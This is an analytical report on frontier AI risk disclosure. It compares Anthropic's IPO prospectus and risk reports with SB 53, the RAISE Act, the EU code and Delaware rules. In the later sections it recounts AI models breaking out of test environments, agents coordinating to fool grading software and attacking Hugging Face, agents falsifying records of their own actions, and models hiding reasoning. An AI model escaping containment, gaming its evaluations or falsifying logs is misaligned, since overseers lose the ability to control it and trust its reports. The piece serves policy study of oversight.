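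The MD&A is meant for explanations like this. Readers could have calculated the size of the swing from the accounts, but managers explained its main causes, which helps investors think about what happens next. For example, Anthropic's margins should improve if it replaces its short-term computing contracts with longer ones.

An MD&A is also useful when the headline figure is misleading. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a CNBC report that Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of the year, mostly because of changes in the estimated value of convertible notes and related liabilities. Without that explanation, a reader might think Anthropic had spent the money.

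The new text on the safety threshold went into the risk factors, which do not have to explain how a risk would affect the company's results in the way an MD&A does. Such an explanation would have been valuable here. In the extract translated by IT之家, Anthropic said it did not intend to let Claude design frontier models fully autonomously without effective human oversight, even if it became technically possible. It was considering a change to its safety framework to keep the development of these models under human control.

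In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning having AI develop better AI, and that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Anthropic may therefore have to choose between keeping people in control and keeping up with competitors. Investors would want to know how its managers expect to handle that choice and what it might cost the company.

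Item 303 could require such a discussion. Anthropic's managers knew about the threshold and were working out what it meant for the company. If they could not rule out that it would lead them to slow research or delay a model, the two-step test would require them to consider the financial consequences and disclose the uncertainty if a material effect was reasonably likely. They may have concluded that the extra safety measures would cost little compared with quarterly revenue of $17 billion. That could well be correct, and they would then have had no reason to use the MD&A to discuss a safety question that many outsiders consider more important than the third-quarter results.

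### Is the prospectus candid?

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot". He complains that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and understated its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

The main sentence about extinction supports him. It begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", according to ABC News, which quotes it in full. Anthropic goes on to say that advanced AI could threaten humanity if developers do not use appropriate safeguards. It does not say there whether its managers share these concerns, and it gives no probability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Readers therefore learn less about the risk from the prospectus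 than from Amodei's interviews.

An outsider could also have predicted most of the warning's content. Before the filing came out, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* parodied Anthropic's risk factors, writing that the company could not guarantee that its products would not cause the collapse of civilisation. The real warning is longer and more careful, but it contains little more information than the parody.

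Mowshowitz's criticism is less convincing for other parts of the text. Anthropic wrote that "our most capable models have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people who want to develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons. It also warned about models that conceal their objectives or corrupt safety research, which are not ordinary software defects. Anthropic seems to have been more direct about what its models had already done than about the catastrophe that worries its own staff.

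Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects instead that the prospectus covers harms such as job losses and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks he compiled with Oxfam, and found that it mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of human skills.

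Chakravorti is right about how the section works, and the law largely explains it, because Item 105 requires companies to disclose what makes their shares risky. Anthropic did name some harms to other people, such as that AI could concentrate wealth and power in ways that "erode trust, harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order". But naming a harm isn't enough, because someone worried about losing their job to AI learns almost nothing from a warning that job losses could damage Anthropic's reputation. The subjects missing from the section are weaker evidence, since Chakravorti chose the entries in the register and a list of 103 risks will nearly always include some that a company left out.

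Other commentators were struck by Anthropic's openness. Mills called the prospectus "unusually candid", and Nolan thought it contained perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public. These descriptions are fair in comparison with the everyday failures that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had listed. But dramatic warnings do not necessarily hurt Anthropic. Ortutay points out that the company courts business customers by emphasising safety, and that the combination of enormous risk and potential is in some ways its main selling point. IT之家 also notes that sceptics may see the warning about self-improving AI as promotion. Anthropic admitted that it had noticed an acceleration in its own research only afterwards, and an investor could take that as a reason to buy.

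The State of AI, a newsletter, argues that Anthropic's warnings carry more weight in the prospectus than in its earlier public statements, because the company now makes them under legal liability. This is true of the factual claims, since investors could sue if Anthropic had invented its finding that the four models did not try to evade oversight. But they would struggle to sue a company for exaggerating a danger that never materialised, so liability does little to make the warning about extinction more credible. The SEC doesn't check either kind of statement for accuracy, as the cover of the prospectus makes clear.

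Chakravorti quotes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". If Claude harms someone, their lawyers could use the prospectus to show that Anthropic knew about the danger. This gives the company a reason to be vague even when investors would benefit from detail.

### How the market responded

On 17 November, a week after the threshold determination, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave a price range of $70 to $78 for 825 million shares. The next day, Anthropic (2026) set the final price above that range and offered more shares. The shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

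Investors clearly wanted the shares despite 93 pages of warnings, but they did not necessarily ignore the warnings. Some may have thought the risks were real and the likely profits large enough to compensate. Others may have welcomed the news about faster research. Nobody can measure the effect of the 10 November revision by the usual method, which is to look at the share price in the days around a filing, because the shares had not yet begun to trade. Mowshowitz found a rough substitute for the share price in prediction markets, which implied a fall of about 4% in Anthropic's value when its third-quarter revenue became public before the revision. Those markets could respond quickly because revenue was a single number that traders could compare with their expectations, whereas the safety warnings contained few such numbers.

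## What must frontier developers already disclose?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually known as SB 53, has required the largest frontier developers to publish safety information since 1 January 2026, whether or not they have sold shares to the public. OpenAI, for example, has to comply even though the public can't yet read anything it has filed with the SEC. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start to apply in 2027, the European Union has its own rules, and Congress is considering a federal version.

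These laws mostly require a company to describe a procedure, report facts about one model, or notify the government of an event. The MD&A instead requires managers to regularly give their judgement about where the company is heading.

### What California makes developers publish

SB 53's main duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

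Unlike the SEC's rules, SB 53 counts harm to anyone and does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage. But its definition leaves out harm that accumulates over many small incidents, such as AI-assisted fraud against millions of people.

A large developer, meaning one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects. These include how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. It must review the framework every year. Within 30 days of any material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change.

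The framework describes a procedure. In it, a company may explain what it will do when a model crosses a threshold without disclosing how close its current models are. The justification for a change to the framework is closer to the MD&A, but the company only has to explain why it changed its rules, and the danger may have changed for different reasons.

SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, which makes some voluntary promises enforceable. Anthropic's framework, for example, commits it to publishing regular risk reports, so California could penalise the company if it just stopped. But a developer can drop such a promise by amending its framework and publishing a reason. Its lawyers also have an incentive to keep the promises vague, because breaches are then harder to prove.

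Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers must report only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under their framework. They can include this information in a system card, the technical document that developers usually publish with a new model.

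These disclosures describe one model on one date. SB 53 does not require a developer to compare the model with its predecessor or to run the same tests again. Suppose a developer's monitoring misses 2% of simulated attacks by one model, 5% by the next and 11% by the third. The developer has to publish only a summary of its results, so it might truthfully describe the risk as acceptable each time. Readers would not learn that the failure rate had more than quintupled. A developer also does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, however capable the model is.

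### What California collects in private

SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. This is the law's closest equivalent to a quarterly report, and it covers what may be the company's most capable models. But the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot request them.

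The word "any" also seems to mean that a developer with no new assessment has nothing to summarise. SB 53 sets no minimum number of assessments, so how often a developer assesses its models depends largely on its own framework. Item 303 has a similar weakness. Even a developer that assesses its models every month does not have to say how it expects the risk to change.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. There are four kinds:

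- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, and this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

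Only the last kind of incident can occur before anyone has been harmed. If a foreign government stole a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, SB 53 would apparently not require the developer to report the theft. It probably would not have required a report on the four Anthropic models that broke into other organisations' systems either, since there is no sign that they injured anyone and Anthropic found no evidence that they tried to evade oversight. Anthropic's prospectus therefore disclosed a type of event that SB 53 does not clearly cover.

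An incident report needs only a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. The public cannot request these reports. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary, which must be anonymised and aggregated. Because there are only a handful of large developers, officials will probably have to keep the summary very general to stop readers from guessing which companies it describes.

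### False statements and penalties

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable at the time are exempt.

The ban resembles Rule 10b-5(b), the rule in the Macquarie case, because it covers a company's statements but probably not its silence. Leaving out something SB 53 specifically requires breaks a separate rule. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish worsening trends, so a developer that never mentions one is probably safe unless the omission makes another statement misleading.

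Only California's attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about that much every eight minutes. In the earlier model of a lawyer's choice between generic and specific warnings, the company lost $50 million in a costly investor lawsuit, so the fines alone would do little to change the lawyer's decision. A public accusation of lying about catastrophic risk would presumably hurt a developer far more than the fine. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but the penalties apply only to large ones.

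The law's protections for employees could help enforce a future narrative duty. Large developers must give staff who work on critical safety risks a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Officers and directors must see these concerns and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except where a concern is about them. This creates a record of what managers knew and when, though it doesn't inform the public directly. A similar record made the SEC's case against Caterpillar easy to prove.

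### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Much of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies SB 53 almost word for word, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the four kinds of incident. But RAISE gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one has occurred. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. RAISE also requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each subject, while SB 53 requires only a description of the developer's approach.

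Large developers must also file a "disclosure statement" every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. It lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, and contains nothing about risk.

The most important difference between the RAISE Act and SB 53 may be that the RAISE Act lets a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would promote safety and transparency. The office might therefore be able to require a management risk narrative without a new statute, which California's regulators cannot do under SB 53. A developer could object that the RAISE Act's examples, such as information after an incident, are much narrower than a regular account of all known trends. Still, this is probably the most direct legal way to require a narrative in the United States.

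Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of this type and the first to require independent audits of frontier developers. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) reports that it closely follows the other two laws, with the same 72-hour deadline and maximum fines as New York's. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start in 2028.

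Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer's auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and have access to unredacted documents. Each year the auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency, explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

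Audits should make it harder for a developer to falsely claim that it follows its framework. But a company could pass every year while its models became harder to control, as long as it followed its own procedures and published the right documents. Public company auditors have a similarly limited role, since they give an opinion on the accounts but not on the MD&A. Auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins warns that accounting firms may lack expertise in AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

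Illinois also requires large developers to publish their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format. The law doesn't require consistent measures, but if developers used them, outsiders could combine the summaries and look for trends themselves.

### What the EU code asks for

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The act presumes this for any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of the US states' threshold. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

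Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model before they put it on the European market. Much of the report is factual and covers the model's capabilities, the developer's tests and the safeguards. The developer must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions in which that reasoning would fail. This is more useful than a conclusion alone because the reader learns which future events should change their mind.

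The report must also describe how the model changes the risks from other models. For example, if a new model's written reasoning has become harder for people to read, the developer should say so, because other safeguards may depend on reading it. Signatories must update the report when they have reason to think their original justification no longer holds. They must update it at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when the model and its risks haven't changed.

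The code goes further than Item 303 by requiring a forecast. In their safety frameworks, signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions.

The EU already requires some of what a management risk narrative would contain, but companies disclose it mainly to the regulator. Signatories need to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Potential fines are much larger than in the United States. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, which for Alphabet would be more than $10 billion.

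### Delaware's statement on public benefit

Anthropic and OpenAI already have a duty to make narrative disclosures, for a different reason. Both are Delaware public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company materially affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

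At least every two years, section 366 of Delaware's corporation law requires such a company to send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted these goals. The statement must set out:

1. the board's objectives;
2. the standards it chose for measuring progress;
3. objective facts, based on those standards, about how well the company met the objectives;
4. an assessment of its success.

This is closer to the MD&A than anything in SB 53 is, because the company must combine facts with its own judgement, not just describe its procedures. The statement also covers more than catastrophic risk. A developer could use it to explain that its models had become harder to monitor, what it had done in response and whether that had worked.

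It would not have to, though. The board chooses both the objectives and the standards, so it could measure progress by the number of safety papers its staff published. The assessment covers what the company has achieved and need not consider what is likely to happen next. Two years between statements is also a very long time in AI development. The company doesn't have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws say otherwise. Anthropic could hardly keep its statement secret now, since anyone can become a shareholder by buying a single share. OpenAI has a much smaller group of shareholders.

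### The FRONTIER Act and its rivals

On 23 July 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws. The July version divided developers into three tiers, in which larger companies also have the duties of smaller ones:

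| Tier | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any revenue | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | $50 million in revenue, and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Published safety framework; annual independent audit; registration |
| Very large | $5 billion and $10 billion respectively | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

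The top tier would have covered roughly five companies. Continuing assessment could reveal a trend that an annual audit misses, but the outside organisation would make the judgement, not the company's managers.

The incident rules were much broader than California's. A developer would have had to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control, or a model using deception to subvert its controls, even if nobody was harmed. Anthropic's four break-ins might have counted as losses of control, depending on how regulators read the term. Yet the bill specified little about a report's content beyond the date, why the event qualified and whether it involved internal use. A regulator could therefore receive ten reports in a year without learning whether the developer expected more incidents the next year.

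The July version would also have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte described this as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The override would probably have stopped New York's new office from adding a narrative duty. Because the bill did not make the override depend on the federal duties, developers could have been left with neither set of rules if a court struck down those duties as unconstitutional.

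The House referred the bill to two committees (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee session to amend it. Subramanyam wanted new rules on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But by mid-September, no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

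Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and it now has two serious rivals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as the strongest AI bills so far. One is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The other is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would now override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

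None of these bills is likely to become law soon. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then. The White House is moving faster on audits. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

### How much of the MD&A is missing?

The table compares the main duties with the MD&A. "Outlook" means a statement of how the company expects risk to change or, for the MD&A, how it expects its finances to change.

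| Duty | What it asks for | Regular? | Public? | Outlook? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (states) | Procedure | Yearly review | Yes | No |
| Transparency report (states) | Facts about one model | At release | Yes | No |
| Internal-use summary (states) | Results of assessments | Usually quarterly | No | Not required |
| Incident report (states) | Event | No | Only in aggregate | No |
| Audit (Illinois, from 2028) | Compliance with procedure | Yearly | Redacted | No |
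| Framework and model report (EU code) | Procedure, facts about one model and some judgement | Often every six months | Summary at most | Partly |
| Public benefit statement (Delaware) | Company's judgement of its success | Every two years | Shareholders | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July version (proposed) | Procedure, facts about one model and events | Yearly audit | Partly | No |
| MD&A | Managers' judgement of results and trends | Quarterly | Yes | Yes |

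Anthropic's announcement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for faster AI research illustrates these gaps. The judgement concerned the company's overall rate of progress, so it did not belong in a transparency report on any one model. Nobody had been hurt and no model had deceived anyone, so meeting the threshold was not an incident. Anthropic had not yet changed its framework, so it had no change to justify. It might have had to tell California in a confidential summary, or the AI Office in an updated report, but the public learned of it from the prospectus.

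If Anthropic makes a similar determination when it is not about to sell shares, outsiders may depend on what it has promised to publish in its own framework and how much detail it chooses to include.

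## How informative are the developers' own risk reports?

Anthropic has promised in its safety framework to publish a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. No law directly requires public reports of this kind. They are the closest thing to a management risk narrative that frontier developers publish, because they cover the whole company and include its own judgement of how dangerous its models are.

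### How Anthropic builds a report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires each risk report to describe the company's models as they stood on a date no more than 30 days before publication. If Anthropic decides that a model used only by its staff could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports, the report must include that model too.

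The first full edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report: February 2026*, took four dangers in turn and treated each in roughly the same way. For automated research, the steps were:

1. Threat: AI that does research by itself could speed up a technical field so much that it upsets the balance of power between countries, or within them.
2. Evidence: in tests, Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, did long software tasks to a high standard. Anthropic still thought it was far from fully automating research.
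3. Safeguards: the company kept monitoring its models for research ability and dangerous goals.
4. Rating: "very low".
5. Plans: Anthropic hoped to develop new tests, especially as the current ones stopped working.

Anthropic also judges whether the benefits of continuing to develop AI justify the risks. In February it concluded that they did.

Staff then remove passages from the public version. The policy allows redactions for legal reasons, trade secrets, public safety and privacy, among others, and the company must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so many people inside the company could object to a misleading public version. Anthropic must commission an outside review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board, asks for one. It must also commission one if a report covers a model that has crossed the company's automated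 research threshold and the redactions stop readers from judging the conclusions.

Two parts of the policy resemble the MD&A. Each report must explain noteworthy changes in safeguards since the last one and list any published safety goals the company missed. But the "Looking forward" section only has to describe how Anthropic plans to monitor and reduce each risk, not forecast how the risk will change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), wanted the company to add a forecast.

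### February and August compared

The second full edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report: August 2026*, came out on 14 August and covered the period up to 15 July. Three of the four ratings had risen, though most news coverage led with the increase for misalignment.

| Danger | February rating | August rating |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings ("sabotage" in February) | Very low but not negligible | Low |
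| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic kept its misalignment risk rating almost unchanged for nearly a year. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk very low but not fully negligible. In April 2026, Anthropic's interim report, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), covered a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and still rated the risk very low, though higher than for earlier models. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, after its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. But it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating, and that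 it had made the change because it was less certain.

Benzinga reports that Anthropic's most concrete tests of automated research had begun to saturate, meaning models score so close to the maximum that the results no longer show whether a new model is better. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and admitted it was less sure of this than before.

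The weapons rating rose because Anthropic found that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). About 50,000 contractors could use these platforms to rate or talk to models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging. Anthropic later searched the contractors' messages with a Claude model, which flagged 1,197 transcripts. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

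Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its February report, so it later corrected its rating for February from very low to low.

A rating can rise for different reasons, which a reader who saw only the four ratings would miss. Anthropic now thinks the danger from known weapons was already low in February, so it may not have grown between the two editions. The misalignment rating rose because the company trusted its own reasoning less. Automated research was the only area where Anthropic described something that was clearly changing in the world, and the company was losing the ability to measure that change.

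The ratings are also given in words rather than probabilities, so readers can tell that Anthropic is more worried than it was, but not by how much. One reader might take "very low" to mean one chance in 10,000, while another might take it to mean one in 100.

A rating can also stay the same while its meaning changes. In February, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered AI that could "significantly help" the people making them. In May, the company narrowed it to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, and described the change in its policy log (Anthropic, 2026) as a way to track the threat better. In August, it said that its models did not meet the new threshold but might give people making such weapons significant help, which means the models could well have met the old one.

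Mowshowitz thinks the new wording is reasonable as a main scenario but worries that Anthropic will ignore other scenarios. He now expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it but seems harmless.

The text around the ratings is much more informative and clearly specific to the company, since no competitor could have published the account of the missing filters. Anthropic also disclosed that in at least 2.7% of training episodes for two of its models, the models' private reasoning had accidentally leaked into the calculation of their rewards. A model that learns from such rewards may learn to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic set a target of less than 0.1%, and readers can check in the next edition whether it was met.

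The report also revealed a model that outsiders hadn't known about and that even knowledgeable readers could not have inferred from the models on sale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described it as apparently more powerful than Anthropic's best public model. Mowshowitz reports that it scored 62.8% on a test of whether AI could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On a broader index of abilities, it was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which he equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that Anthropic built it mainly for internal research.

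### Do the ratings hold up?

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of these reports. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February edition did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the rating on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because its own tests and several weeks of public use suggested that the model could not automate research.

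METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all the research itself. This possibility proved important, since Anthropic seems to have met its threshold in November through faster progress.

The August edition did better as a warning. It reported that Anthropic's research was much faster, its tests were saturating and its confidence had fallen, so readers should have expected the company to reach the threshold fairly soon, which it did within three months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, gave a stronger warning. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met what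 appears to be the same threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data, so it could dispute the report's substance as well as its wording.

For misalignment, the reports have followed events more than they have predicted them. Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models on 30 July, two weeks before it raised its misalignment risk rating. A fourth break-in happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic did not discover it until August, so it did not know about the break-in when it published its "very low but not negligible" rating for that model in February.

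Outside reviewers could not have known about it either. METR (2026) reviewed a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and accepted the rating, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

A disclosure duty based on what managers know can miss incidents they don't know about. Anthropic apparently wrote its February report in good faith, but the report did not include a break-in by the model it covered.

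### What the other developers publish

OpenAI's nearest equivalent is *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026. It disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. These facts are specific, and a later document could show whether the system had become faster or slower. To judge the danger, readers would also need to know how often OpenAI has had to use it.

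OpenAI has separate documents for its own rules and for the law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how its practices fit the rules in California and the European Union. The older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how OpenAI manages severe risks, and may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also plans to use separate documents to meet legal requirements that go beyond its own policy. If legislators required a risk narrative, developers might write another compliance document and keep their most interesting material elsewhere.

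Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published safety frameworks, which mostly describe procedures. In August, The Next Web wrote that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about failures in their own safeguards. Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. If that is accurate, the informal remark reveals more about xAI's approach than a list of procedures would.

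The developers' documents therefore differ a great deal, as the third test requires, but the differences are hard to interpret. Anthropic has admitted to more failures than Meta. This could mean that Anthropic has more failures, looks harder for them, or is more willing to publish them. Readers can't tell which explanation is right until the other companies report on the same subjects.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

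In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software in a supposedly closed environment when some of the models broke out and attacked Hugging Face. The case is a useful check on self-reporting because OpenAI had published a lot about this kind of risk beforehand and let outsiders investigate afterwards.

OpenAI had correctly identified hacking as a danger. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk* (Coulton, 2025) reported that in December 2025 the company assumed in its planning that new models could pose a "high" risk. It intended to use several layers of safeguards and set up an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders. An expert who read this would have learned that OpenAI took hacking seriously, but not that its test environments were easy to escape.

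Afterwards, OpenAI became much more concrete. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI called its safety rules outdated, tightened the isolation of its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

It also invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, who spent six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had set up a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Until then, people had believed that only one or two agents were responsible,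 according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

METR also changed the account of why it happened. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, and they worked together on ways to fool the grading software. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked, not to steal the answers. Some also researched how to alter the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR checked contained small falsified passages. This finding matters beyond one incident because anyone who writes a risk report relies on such records.

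The difference between one or two agents and 700 is large enough to change an expert's view. Hundreds of agents organising themselves suggest a problem with how the company trains or contains its models, whereas a single misbehaving agent could be a fluke.

METR's investigation also had limits. OpenAI could redact unpublished information, although METR says that all important redactions were mentioned. The investigation left out earlier incidents in training and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The three people working on it had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admitted that wanting developers to keep inviting investigators in affected some judgement calls in the drafting.

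METR studied what the agents did, but not what OpenAI's managers knew or when they knew it, which is the most important question for a duty modelled on the MD&A. OpenAI set the inquiry to cover dates from 26 June because there had been some precursor activity before the main attack. If managers had noticed those early signs in June, they would have had something to disclose in a quarterly narrative. Otherwise, an honest narrative would have been as uninformative as the documents OpenAI had already published.

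Anthropic's experience was similar. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. The search missed another set of transcripts, which staff noticed only while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about. At both companies, the public got a fuller account after outsiders became involved.

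### Is the candour selective?

A sceptic can say that Anthropic chooses what to admit, and that admissions suit a company whose brand is safety. There is decent evidence for the first claim. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. The model's review called the misalignment section largely faithful but more reassuring in one place than the full record justified. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, one of the most informative about how its models behave, when it could have included a more abstract version. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair and published them, but it did not publish the incident.

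A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a House Democrat, also listed questions about the break-ins that Anthropic had not fully answered. It asked which models and what period the 141,006 test runs covered, and how close one model had come to obtaining money. Three break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000, but that rate means little unless readers know whether the runs came from old, weak models or new ones.

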